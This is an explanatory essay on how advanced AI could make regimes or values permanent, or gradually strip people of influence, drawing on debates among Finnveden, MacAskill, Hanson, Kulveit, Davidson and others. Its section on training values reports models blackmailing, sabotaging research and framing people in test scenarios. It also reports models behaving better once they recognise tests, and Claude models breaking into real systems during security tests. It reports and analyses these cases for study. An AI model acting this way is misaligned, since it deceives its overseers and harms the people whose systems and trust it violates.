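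Companies also make agreements to escape competition, but these can leave them with less need to satisfy their customers. Nintil gives the example of PayPal and its rival X.com, which merged in 2000 when both feared that a financial crash would ruin them before either could win. Makers of the cathode ray tubes in old televisions formed a cartel as demand fell, which Nintil regards as a sensible way to shrink an industry. But the cartel also raised prices for customers, and European regulators fined the tube makers more than a billion euros for price fixing.

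Slack, meaning resources beyond what a competitor needs to survive, also protects unprofitable activities. Suppose a company sells a product for $100 that costs $98 to make. If human review of its decisions adds $3 per unit, the company loses $1 on each sale and has to stop the reviews or close. A company whose product costs only $70 to make could pay for the same reviews and keep $27. Nintil points out that hardly any real market is as competitive as the textbook version, so most companies have some room to do things that do not maximise profit.

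Slack can run out, as it did on the rats' island and as it does when high profits attract rivals. It can also grow. People escaped the rats' fate after the Industrial Revolution, when output began to rise faster than population, and birth rates in rich countries later fell below replacement level. Advanced AI could create enormous slack by making everything cheaper, or remove it by letting competitors copy themselves as fast as resources allow.

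A monopoly has the most secure slack, but nothing obliges it to use that slack for anything good. Because its customers have nowhere else to go, it could keep people in charge for decades at little risk, or ignore everyone for just as long. Any limit strong enough to stop competition has the same problem, because it gives somebody enough power to become a threat. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would require restraining some competitors, but he warns that the power to do so could lead to tyranny or a world where nothing new can grow.

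### The pace of AI development in 2026

AI development looks like a race that many participants would prefer to slow. AP-NORC's poll *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) found that 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. That July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had asked the US government, in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" the automation of AI research.

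In September, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for a slowdown, and Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei, who opposes a general pause, proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block dangerous training. The law would also make developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

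A company that waited 90 days on its own would fall behind rivals that didn't, so it has a reason to ask for a law instead. Suppose two developers each need 180 days to build a new generation of models. In 1,080 days, or about three years, a developer that waited 90 days after each generation would complete four, and a rival that never waited would complete six. If both waited, they would stay level, but competition law might forbid them to arrange the delay between themselves. An American law would solve the problem only among American developers, which is why the employees' letter asked for an international effort.

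We can't tell from public statements which kind of trap this is. If each company would rather slow down with the others than win alone, reliable inspections might be enough. But a company can praise a slowdown because it expects the idea to fail, or because it is ahead and wants to stay there. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the industry would use the rules for its own benefit. The letter makes private worries public, as an unexpectedly large protest does, but it is a request for government action, whereas the members of the footbinding societies promised to change their own behaviour.

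The case is not yet evidence of a stable state. One poll does not measure how much people would give up for slower development, or whether they will still want it in five years. Amodei's plan was only weeks old in early December, so governments had hardly had time to respond, let alone try a slowdown and see it fail. Many of those involved also want the race to continue, including people who expect great benefits from AI or fear that China would take the lead. People who object can still influence the outcome. Voters can elect a different Congress, and AI companies still need engineers, who can refuse to work, although the engineers' leverage will shrink if AI systems take over more of the research.

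Evidence of a stable state would have to come from attempts to leave it. For example, Congress might pass a limit with wide support, then suspend it a year later because a foreign competitor had caught up, and the next two governments might do the same. A company that slowed down alone and lost its customers would be weaker evidence, because it would show only that nobody can leave alone. Chinese parents could have said the same of footbinding in 1870, and that practice later ended.

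## Rulers or machines that can prevent change

Even when people agree on a change and know that they agree, a government with enough force can prevent it. Such governments have been common, but nearly all have eventually fallen. Finnveden and colleagues name four things that brought them down and argue that advanced AI could remove each one.

### What ended earlier regimes

Foreign intervention is the most obvious threat to a regime. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after twelve years because Germany lost the Second World War. Prosperity abroad can also weaken a regime. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people in freer countries were visibly richer and happier. A world government would face no foreign armies and no such comparison. No world government has existed, but Finnveden and colleagues point out that one has been technically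 possible only for a short time, so its absence so far is weak evidence about the future.

Rulers also grow old and die. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985 after three elderly Soviet leaders had died within two and a half years. Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and China. AI might speed up medicine enough to end ageing, and AI systems themselves don't age. But an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer without ageing. Ending ageing would therefore matter much more if the other dangers to rulers were also removed.

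New technology can favour new values. Farming brought people together in larger groups and made hierarchy more useful, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. This source of change would end if people had invented nearly everything important. It could also end earlier if one group were so far ahead that no invention could let a rival catch up.

The last cause is revolt from within. Some revolts succeed because soldiers or officials join them or stand aside, which automated security forces would not do. Others succeed because the population is strong enough to defeat the regime's supporters. A regime with enough loyal machines could watch everyone. In 2022, renting roughly as much computing power as a human brain is thought to use cost about $10 an hour, or $88,000 a year. Using that much computing power to watch each of eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion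 a year, seven times the output of the world economy. If the price fell a hundredfold, the cost would be about 7% of that output. In the past, the price of computing has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade.

Finnveden and colleagues think far less surveillance would probably be enough. The regime would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or leaving for parts of space it does not control.

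They do not present the four causes as a complete list. They argue that the instability of past regimes is weak evidence against stable regimes in the future, because the known causes of that instability could disappear. This is reasonable, but a regime would have to escape all the causes at once, since one that had eliminated death and rebellion could still lose a war.

### A constitution that an AI enforces

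In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill retells their central example. Suppose that, once AI can do everything people can, one power dominates the world. It could be a country, a company, an alliance or a world government. Its leaders want a particular constitution to hold forever, so they take four steps:

1. They train an AI to understand the constitution and to have its enforcement as a goal.
2. They give the AI the means to enforce it. The AI might run the country itself. Or every military and police robot might obey the constitution, refer unclear cases to the AI, and stop anyone from building robots loyal to something else.
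3. They store copies of the AI in many places, so that no single accident or attack can destroy them all.
4. As the AIs that do the daily work learn and change, the leaders' system reloads the original AI to check that the newer ones still have the same goals.

Digital copies protect very well against random damage. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of storing a particular digit wrongly, and a computer uses the digit that most copies contain. The chance of a wrong result is about 0.03% with three copies, 0.001% with five, and one in 82 million with nine. However, this works only if the copies fail independently. If training gave the original AI a mistaken interpretation of the constitution, all nine copies would contain the same mistake, and comparing them would not reveal it.

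MacAskill compares the last step to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to explain the US Constitution, instead of relying on the Supreme Court. In 1791, four years after the convention that drafted the text, the real Madison and Hamilton disagreed about whether it allowed Congress to create a national bank. Hamilton argued that it did, and Madison argued that it did not. In 1816 Madison, by then president, signed a law creating another such bank. A stored copy of the Madison of 1787 could not have learned from those years and remained the same as the Madison of 1787.

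Finnveden and colleagues anticipate this difficulty. The regime could start many copies of the original AI, give each one the facts of the new situation in a different order, and have them discuss it until they agreed. If they never agreed, the regime could choose a tolerable option and keep its AIs from considering the question again. At the extreme, it could ban philosophy or halt technological progress to prevent new questions. The regime needs a settled reading of its constitution, but that reading doesn't have to be wise or even coherent.

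The plan depends on four assumptions. One power must dominate, or several must keep a permanent balance. The AI must have the goal its makers intended. That goal must not drift as the AI learns. And the system must not be destroyed by an outside shock, such as an asteroid.

Two countries might make a balance of power last by building AIs to enforce a treaty between them, provided that each could inspect the other's machines. A balance could also last if defence became permanently easier than attack. MacAskill thinks this could happen if people settle other star systems and each system is easy to defend. Whoever arrived first could then keep what they had claimed.

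### Long-lived rulers and designed successors

A ruler might prefer to stay in charge in person. MacAskill imagines that Stalin could have uploaded his mind to a computer in the 1950s, or trained an AI to imitate him closely, and then filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. This example may exaggerate how stable such a government would be. Finnveden and colleagues note that copies of one person could come into conflict, since each would want its own happiness. Stalin had many of his closest colleagues shot, and copies of him might not have trusted one another either. An AI designed to care only about the regime would be a safer choice for the regime's founders.

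Rulers could also design future generations. Most new minds would probably be AI systems, whose makers could choose their desires, and parents might one day be able to do the same for their children. A dictator would not have to spy on subjects designed never to want to rebel. Even without a dictator, each generation might build its own moral opinions into the next. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better ideas replace them. If moral progress works in a similar way, it would stop once each generation was designed to share the moral opinions of the one before.

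A believer who could edit their own mind might make both their faith and their wish to keep it immune to any evidence. If that person also held power for thousands of years, nobody could ever persuade them to give up that faith.

None of these technologies has to be ready when a regime begins. In "lock-in escape velocity", rulers use a short period of security to obtain a longer one, which makes such a regime easier to start. A government could first secure a few decades of stability, then develop better technology, and decide later which values to make permanent. MacAskill concludes that the point of no return could come well before anyone can make a regime last forever.

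Rulers may still lose power eventually if their security improves too slowly. Suppose their chance of losing power is 1/2 in the first decade, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third, and so on. Their position gets safer every decade, yet their chance of still being in power after n decades is 1 / (n + 1), which is 1% after 99 decades and keeps falling towards zero. If the risk halves every decade instead, they have a real chance of never losing power. Nobody knows which sequence a real regime would resemble, and we could not tell from two or three safe decades.

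The same process might also protect people's ability to decide. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (2025), MacAskill suggests that a country leading in AI could pause development for a month to think, then extend the pause if it needed more time. One reader objected that a ruler keeps wanting power, whereas people who are deliberating may change their minds about deliberation itself, so their pauses need not get longer. The reader also pointed out that a temporary constitution could gradually become permanent if it were renewed for longer each time.

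### Obedience to past wishes

An AI-enforced constitution responds fully to what its few founders wanted when they wrote it, but not to what anyone wants later. Suppose the founders write in 2050 that no building may have more than five storeys. In 2350 every living person wants taller buildings, and the AI still prevents them. If the founders had written "ten", the buildings of 2350 could have had ten storeys.

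It therefore differs from an economy or a culture that has drifted out of everyone's control, where the result would have been much the same whatever anyone had wanted. It also differs from an ordinary dictatorship, because a dictator has present wishes and people can use flattery, threats or persuasion to influence them. They can also wait for the dictator to die. The AI has nothing to gain from a bargain. Even the founders may be powerless. If one of them regretted the rule about buildings in 2051 and tried to change it, the AI would stop that founder like anyone else.

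Wills and trusts already give some force to the wishes of the dead, but the AI would replace the living judges who interpret them and the living legislators who can change the law.

The society's responsiveness depends on the wording of the constitution. If the AI must obey whatever the founder currently wants, the result is a dictatorship with a very loyal army. The society still responds to its people if the AI must instead carry out the result of every free election. The same system could therefore guard against an unresponsive equilibrium or create one.

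### Hanson's objections

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that any of this is likely. His review *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* responds to MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, which made an earlier version of the argument. He mainly argues that immortality guarantees neither stable values nor control of the world. Companies, cities and nations have no natural lifespan, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age either, but it "rots" and needs constant repair. As for control, biologists until recently thought that individual bacteria were immortal, yet bacteria compete fiercely.

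This is a good answer to anyone who relies on immortality alone, but a weaker one to the four-step plan, because no company can bring back its founder exactly as she was on the first day to inspect the current managers. Software degrades largely because the systems around it change. A regime that stopped all technological change might avoid this problem, but one that kept innovating would have to keep adapting its AI.

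Hanson also thinks that a takeover of the world would require "foom", his and others' term for one AI improving itself so quickly that it overtakes everybody else. He has long doubted that this will happen. But the argument of Finnveden and colleagues does not depend on a sudden takeover, because they assume that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution. Such an agreement would be hard to reach, as attempts to end arms races have shown.

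Power might also become concentrated gradually. *The Economics of Power Consolidation* (Papazyan, 2026) models families that compete by accumulating power, which makes them more likely to win later conflicts over resources. In the model, a few families generally end up with most of the power and resources when the society is large and nothing checks this competition. This result is theoretical, and because it concerns groups within one society, it only indirectly supports the idea that one country could dominate the rest.

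Hanson adds that any power that ruled the Earth would still meet rival alien civilisations in about a billion years. Its unchallenged rule would therefore not last forever, but people born before then could still live their whole lives under it.

MacAskill's book recommends limits on competition between countries and values, so that humanity has time to reflect before anything becomes permanent. Hanson's most troubling objection is that an authority strong enough to impose these limits could itself bring about the lock-in, and faster than competition would. MacAskill recognises part of the problem and calls it the "lock-in paradox": people may need to make some institutions permanent to stop worse ones from becoming permanent. The remedy's safety depends on whether people could still remove the authority, which is uncertain.

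### Can developers reliably train values?

AI companies already attempt a modest version of the first step. Anthropic trains its Claude models on *Claude's Constitution*, a long document about how they should behave, but warns that their behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals". The company can still rewrite the document, and the current version, from January 2026, replaced an earlier one.

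Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested how well such training works. They put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The model did so 22% of the time. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in very similar situations lowered the rate only to 15%. When the examples also included careful ethical reasoning, it fell to about 3%.

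Training on quite different examples, in which a user faces a dilemma and the AI gives advice, lowered the rate to about 1%. This took 3 million tokens (pieces of words), while examples resembling the test needed about 85 million for a similar result. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader audit. But the rate was 19% when Kutasov and colleagues left out one step, in which Claude rewrote the answers to fit the constitution more closely.

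In another experiment, researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, and its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. Improvements from this kind of training lasted through a later round of reinforcement learning. This is the study's strongest evidence against drift, but it is weak because the later training also rewarded harmless behaviour. A proper test would reward the model for behaviour that conflicts with its values, and would run for much longer.

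Other results favour would-be founders. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that two models with identical later training can adopt different values if they first learn from different descriptions of how they should behave, so what the founders write could matter a great deal. AI may also help with the training. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI systems look for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattery. The best AI methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. These AI methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. However, each of these failures had a benchmark that measured success, and no one has a benchmark for enforcing a constitution faithfully for a thousand years.

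Checking later versions against the original may be harder than training the original. Claude Sonnet 4.5 once scored 0% for misbehaviour on Anthropic's tests, partly because it recognised them as tests. The rate was about 8% when researchers partly suppressed this recognition, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. To address this problem, Finnveden and colleagues propose making the testers at least as capable as the AI they test and inspecting its internal workings directly.

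Inspecting a model's internals is becoming more necessary. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so inspectors who read the written reasoning may miss more. He also writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", meaning that it may change a model's behaviour only in narrow contexts. In *Teaching Claude Why*, training on cases close to the test improved the test score but not the results of wider audits, which is consistent with this claim.

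In the summer of 2026, Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the break-ins to poor operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. An AI with those faults would be a dangerous guardian of a constitution, because it might persuade itself that the text allowed whatever it was about to do.

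Today's methods are clearly not good enough for the founders' purpose. But as a dominant power, the founders would not have to worry about competitors as today's companies do, so they could use slow and expensive methods and keep to AI of roughly human ability. Finnveden and colleagues therefore expect this easier version of the problem to be solvable with enough time and investment.

Even if the AI failed to uphold the constitution as the founders intended, people would not necessarily regain their influence. If it misunderstood the constitution slightly and then defended its own version, the founders would be disappointed, but everyone else would be just as powerless. Faulty training therefore threatens the founders' control more than the regime's stability. Continual drift would be more likely to end a regime, because the AIs might come to disagree with one another.

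### How long it could last

The philosopher Toby Ord estimates a risk of about one in 10,000 that natural disasters will destroy humanity this century or cause a collapse from which it never recovers. If the risk stayed the same every century, humanity would have about a 37% chance of surviving it for a million years. A regime run by machines could do better, because machines don't catch diseases and could run on nuclear power if dust from an asteroid impact blocked the sun. Finnveden and colleagues are less sure that such a regime could withstand hacking, since a single flaw might cause trouble everywhere in a very centralised world.

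Finnveden and colleagues are most confident that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could stop growing and inventing. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, and that the arguments robustly support at least a 20% chance of this being feasible. They consider the arguments about storing goals and defending a dominant institution solid, and those about alignment and drift less certain. All these judgements are about what powerful people could achieve if they tried, and they say much less about whether anyone will.

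MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes differ, to fall by about a third this century. Suppose, for example, that the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with equal chances today. The variance would fall by a third if a well-informed observer in 2100 gave one of the outcomes a probability of about 79%. MacAskill attributes most of the expected fall to causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover, such as AI-enforced institutions and concentrated power. He presents the figure as his own view and doesn't derive it from a model. A constitution that protected free elections for a million years would also reduce the variance, so the figure isn't an estimate of the chance that people will lose control.

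## Whether the systems would correct one another

A society can recover from the failure of one system if the other two repair it. For example, culture and the state corrected the economy's use of child labor in Britain's textile mills. Around 1830, competition gave mill owners a strong reason to employ small children for twelve hours a day. Campaigners and doctors turned public opinion against the practice, and in 1833 Parliament banned children under nine from most textile mills and appointed inspectors to enforce the ban.

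For all three systems to fail for good, something has to stop them from correcting one another. Kulveit and colleagues rely on three premises:

1. The systems influence one another, but nothing ensures that this influence serves people. Money can buy a law that protects workers or one that speeds up their replacement.
2. A repair makes people depend more on whichever system carries it out.
3. The same incentives act on all three systems. A company, a ministry and a broadcaster can each save money by replacing people with AI.

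### How far a failure would spread

Mutual influence can also keep the systems responsive to people. In the discussion of *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson asked why the three systems, which start out responsive, wouldn't keep one another that way. David Krueger, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, agreed that the economy and culture are closely linked but thought they could just as easily fail together.

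This disagreement depends on how strongly losses of influence in one system cause losses in the other, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose people lose 10 points of influence over the economy because of automation. Each point lost there leads to the loss of half a point in politics, because people have less money for campaigns. Each point lost in politics leads to the loss of another half point in the economy, because the laws become less favourable. Each round of losses is smaller than the last, and the totals approach 13.3 points in the economy and 6.7 in politics. If both effects are 0.9 instead of 0.5, the totals approach 52.6 and 47.4. If both are above 1, each round is larger than the last, and the losses continue until people have no influence left.

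Failures reinforce one another, but whether they end in a mild loss or a total one depends on how strong the links are, and nobody has measured that.

The third premise matters because it makes a joint failure more likely. If each system had an independent 10% chance of failing, all three would fail together 0.1% of the time. With a common cause, they could fail together up to 10% of the time. AI is a plausible common cause, but the incentive to replace people varies. A company saves money by replacing its call centre staff, while a politician who replaces the staff of a popular local clinic may lose an election.

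Countries differ too. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička expects AI to spread at different speeds in different places. The European Union may absorb job losses better because of its rules on workers' rights and social security. People in a country that was going wrong could then see a better arrangement abroad, as Soviet citizens did. But if the countries that protected people grew more slowly, they would be under pressure to drop those protections.

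### An income for everyone

The second premise is easiest to see in the most popular remedy for lost wages, in which the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income. In the following example, the government taxes both wages and income from capital at 30%, then raises only the capital rate to 60% to fund the payments.

| | Before automation | After automation, no payments | After automation, with payments |
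|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Wages | 60 | 10 | 10 |
| Payments from the government | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Wages and payments together | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Share of tax revenue that comes from wages | 60% | 5% | 3% |

The payments give people more to spend than before, so growers and cafés care about people's tastes again. But households' spending power now depends on a government that gets almost nothing from their work. If the government halved the payments, households would lose 43% of their income and the government would save 30 units. Before automation, a government that angered workers risked a strike that would cut its revenue.

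When automation makes people depend on payments from the state, the state becomes what Kulveit calls "a more load-bearing component of the system". The payments keep the economy responsive to people's preferences only as long as the state responds to those preferences, and the same automation weakens people's influence over the state.

Using one system to correct another can make people more dependent on the system making the correction. A government could protect people from manipulative AI companions by licensing only the honest ones, but officials would then decide what counts as honest. If people relied on rich donors to monitor the government, they would depend more on the economy.

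Such repairs may still succeed. Germany introduced public pensions in 1889, which moved much of the burden of supporting old people from families to the state, and the system has survived two world wars and several changes of regime. But its contributors have always been workers who expected to retire, and for much of that time they could vote or strike. The system's survival therefore doesn't show that a state would keep supporting people it didn't need.

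### Misaligned machines or a few powerful people

Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that in the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment, either the AI systems are misaligned, so they don't do what people want, or power ends up with a few people instead of with nobody. He asks how the presidents of the United States and China and the heads of the leading AI companies would lose control if their AI systems served them well. They would have honest advice and a strong reason to avoid losing everything, and only a few dozen people would have to agree. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

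Davidson also doubts that AI could stay slightly misaligned for long. He expects developers to put millions of AI researchers to work on alignment, each thinking perhaps a hundred times as fast as a person. If these researchers were aligned well enough to make some progress, each generation could help improve the next. If they weren't, they might be sabotaging the work, which would be a more familiar danger, or people would probably notice that it was failing. AI would therefore tend to become either well aligned or badly misaligned, with few stable states in between. Davidson allows for exceptions, such as companies that know how to make AI truthful but find that flattery sells better.

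Kulveit replied that the answer depends on what "aligned" means. If it means that an AI does what its developer wants and approves of, he thinks everyone could still lose power. If it means that an AI carries out what humanity would want after careful thought, he agrees that this loss of power could not happen, but that is a far more demanding standard.

He applies this distinction to a government's AI systems. If the systems are loyal to the state as an institution, officials may end up approving whatever they propose, leaving no person with real power. If the systems are loyal to the president, the republic becomes a personal dictatorship, which citizens and much of the state would resist. Davidson asked why the officials wouldn't foresee this and change the systems' goals, and why an AI loyal to the state wouldn't pursue the state's official purpose of protecting its people.

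Duvenaud has sketched one possible answer. In his scenario, some officials want the government's AI to care about world peace, while others want it to put their own country first. They compromise on muddled instructions, which rival factions keep trying to rewrite. The AI ends up serving the growth of some part of the government, and everyone outside that part is permanently sidelined. This is a believable way to get bad instructions, but a faction that managed to rewrite them would hold power. The scenario therefore supports Davidson's prediction of power concentration at least as well as the prediction of a system that nobody controls.

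Krueger thinks people might give up control knowingly. An owner might accept a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting an AI take over afterwards. If enough owners did this, the rest would have to do the same to avoid falling behind. Davidson objected that such an AI would be misaligned, because an aligned one would keep serving the owner's interests. Krueger disagreed, because the owner would be getting the deal they had asked for.

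Krueger is right that nobody has deceived this owner. But the owner would have no reason to accept the deal unless an AI that will eventually take over were much more useful than one that stays loyal. Krueger does expect "extreme safety/performance trade-offs", but that is a forecast about engineering, and his example gives no evidence for it.

If Davidson is right, most people would still lose their influence, but they would face a few dozen powerful people who could change their own minds or fall out with one another.

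### Honest advisers

Several readers of *Gradual Disempowerment* objected that AI systems loyal to individuals would warn those individuals in time. Suppose a minister asks such an adviser about a plan to automate the ministry. The adviser predicts that the plan would leave the minister with no real authority within ten years, so the minister rejects it. The minister only has to want to keep the job, and doesn't need public spirit or an agreement with anyone else. Shareholders and generals would have similar reasons to ask.

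Duvenaud accepted that truthful advisers might be enough, but asked why political leaders so often appoint or listen to bad ones now. He cited the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who calls this pattern "conservation of wisdom". If people lack wisdom, an AI that gives them what they want won't supply it. A minister who hates bad news can choose a perfectly obedient adviser that doesn't deliver any.

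Davidson, considering a similar problem, doubts that companies would stop selling truthful AI altogether. AI has to be accurate wherever customers can check its answers, and that accuracy may carry over to questions they can't check. Companies could also keep truthful models for their own use, which is plausible but would protect the people inside those companies better than their customers.

A truthful adviser might also be unable to help. Kulveit imagines one that confirms that a user is losing influence and that only a massive government reform would prevent this. The adviser says it can't explain how to bring about the reform, because that might be illegal and other AI systems loyal to the government are watching, and it offers mental health advice instead.

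Good advice may not be enough when groups compete for power either. Krueger describes a contest between two teams of people and AI systems in which only the team with more power after a week survives. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B gives the same instruction but adds that its people must stay in charge. Krueger predicts that Team A will survive but that its people will no longer be in charge.

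This follows almost entirely from the rule that the weaker team dies. Suppose instead that both teams can survive, and that keeping people in charge makes Team B 2% smaller each year than it would otherwise be. After about 34 years, Team B is half the size of Team A, but its people are still in charge. Falling slightly behind can be fatal in a war, but two companies that sell different things can usually both survive. The adviser objection is therefore strongest where competition leaves people some room to act on what they learn.

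### How the British Crown lost its power

Kulveit's comparison with the British king, who has almost no say over the taxes collected in his name, suggests that people can keep formal power while losing real control. Duvenaud made the same comparison in an interview with Robert Wiblin, saying that kings once had absolute power and ended up as figureheads with "very little room to manoeuvre".

A critic in the discussion of *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replied that the British monarchy did not lose its power smoothly, and that the execution of Charles I in 1649 was only the start. James II lost his throne in 1688 after he also defied Parliament, and his successor accepted much tighter limits. When Britain later imposed unpopular taxes on its American colonies, they broke away. After the French executed Louis XVI in 1793, Britain's kings had good reason to give up their remaining powers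 peacefully. The critic concluded that the equivalent would be AI systems seizing some countries by force while others surrendered to avoid the same fate, which is much closer to an ordinary AI takeover story.

The critic is right about the seventeenth century, but later history fits Kulveit's comparison better. No British monarch has lost the throne to a revolution since 1688. Yet the Crown has not refused to approve a law since 1708 or dismissed a government since 1834, and in 1760 it gave up the income from its lands for a fixed allowance. Formal powers can therefore fade without a fight, at least once earlier fights have shown who would win.

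Another participant offered a different reason for the decline. Medieval lords needed a king to settle their disputes, and they could remove one who became too unpopular. As kings came closer to the absolute power they had always claimed, the lords had less reason to put up with them.

Kings also lost power because Parliament could refuse the taxes they needed to fight wars. Humanity would be in a similar position to those kings if it lived on what machines produced and had no way to enforce its claims. The case shows how a ruler can become a figurehead, but it is not a precedent for power passing from humans to machines, because the Crown's power went first to Parliament and then gradually to millions of voters.

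### Resistance and slow institutions

According to Jedlička, scenarios like this one include only the feedback that makes things worse and leave out the conflict that might stop them. People decide what a new technology means, blame somebody for its effects and organise. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike over AI, among other things, and some opponents of AI have tried to corrupt its training data.

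Jedlička expects AI to divide societies. People whose jobs depend on the AI industry could form a bloc of "AI-loyalists", and those who lose their work or independence could form a movement against them. The people losing work now are often skilled professionals, who may organise better than earlier workers did. The expectation of very powerful AI could cause such an upheaval before the technology exists, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity". The upheaval could halt the development people feared, and their expectation would then prove wrong.

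In the earlier example, resistance would help if it weakened the links between the systems. Suppose protesters won strict limits on corporate political spending and better protection for people's incomes, and these lowered both effects from 0.9 to 0.5. The loss of economic influence would then be 13.3 points instead of 52.6.

But the historical cases also show how much the success of resistance depends on leverage. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death in 1812, troops put down the Luddites, and the machines stayed. Hollywood writers struck for 148 days in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI, largely because the studios still needed them. People may be angriest about automation after it has taken their jobs, when a strike would no longer disrupt much.

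Jedlička acknowledges that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order and delay change for decades, or even settle a society's path permanently. Societies have often escaped technological traps, but he warns against assuming that they always will. He also thinks events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before a revolution interrupts them. His critique is therefore a good reason to doubt that people would lose power smoothly, but it doesn't show that they would win the conflicts along the way. The threat of revolt in oil states raises the same question of whether people could win.

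Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society at a pace limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by progress in AI itself. They see institutions as an important source of stability but think they need serious reform. They think resilience, or a society's ability to cope with harm, is the most neglected defence against AI's risks. Two of them compared AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). American factories took about forty years to reorganise around electric motors, and governments might be just as slow to replace their officials with AI.

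Slow change would give people time to notice a problem while they could still correct it, but slow institutions also delay the correction. If a ministry takes twenty years to automate its work and parliament takes thirty to regulate the result, the delay has not helped. Delay also only postpones the outcome if the incentives stay the same and nobody uses the time to fix the problem.

### Remedies that would have to last

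Davidson suggests leaving most of the work on this problem until later, when people will understand it better and have AI to help them. Waiting makes sense if people will still be able to respond later, but this problem is the loss of that ability. Workers who could win a new tax today by threatening to strike might not be able to in twenty years. Any remedy they adopt today also has to keep working after their strikes are no longer a threat.

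The easiest first step is to track how much influence people still have over each system, as Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to do. For instance, a statistical office could report how often policy changes within five years of a lasting change in public opinion, or how many of a ministry's automated decisions an official could still overturn in practice.

People may not act on what measurements warn them about, and a government that dislikes the results may stop publishing them. In 2007 Argentina's government replaced key staff at the national statistics office, which then reported implausibly low inflation for years. The government later fined private economists who published higher estimates. Argentines could still see the prices in shops, but a loss of political influence is much harder to see without good data. Measurements of political influence would probably last longer if several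 independent groups collected them in different countries.

**Taxes on AI use** could replace some of the revenue that governments would lose as wages disappeared. A formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood gives the largest share of a country's output that taxes on work can raise:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is capital's share of income, and ε measures how strongly taxable work responds to taxes. If ε is 0.5, the limit falls from 46% to 9.5% of output as capital's share rises from 40% to 90%.

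Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, propose a tax on the tokens that an AI model processes for its customers. With a 10% tax, a provider that charges $1 for tokens would owe $0.10. The customer's government would collect the tax, so a country without AI companies would still receive money. Cloud companies would check the number of tokens. If they couldn't verify it, the government would charge a standard amount based on average use of that type of model, and as a last resort auditors would inspect how the model produced its answers.

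Much of the work needed for a token tax isn't done. Irwin and colleagues say that researchers have not yet worked out how to count tokens from outside or set standard amounts. A company could avoid the tax by running an open model on its own computers. The United States has already threatened tariffs against countries that tax its digital companies, and could do so again. A large group of countries acting together would be harder to pressure than a single country.

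Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass the tax while they still have an incentive to look after citizens, but suggest applying it only once AI brings transformative growth or profits. Governments can do both only if they pass the law early and include a trigger that applies the tax automatically. Companies would then have years to lobby for repeal before anyone received money from the tax.

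The tax would apply to sales to final customers but not to sales between businesses. This avoids discouraging investment, but it could leave a machine-run economy mostly untaxed. If consumers bought 5% of all AI services, a 10% tax would raise 0.5% of total spending on AI services.

A government would have its own reasons to keep a tax meant to fund payments to people, because it would need the money. It would have much less reason to keep making the payments. The tax is therefore likely to outlast people's leverage, but the payments may not.

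**Broad ownership of capital** is meant to solve that problem by giving people assets instead of a yearly payment. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson suggests the state could use taxes on AI to give everyone some money, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the interest. Each person would have an income that didn't depend on a new political decision every year. To take it away, the government would have to seize property openly, which is harder than letting a payment fall behind inflation.

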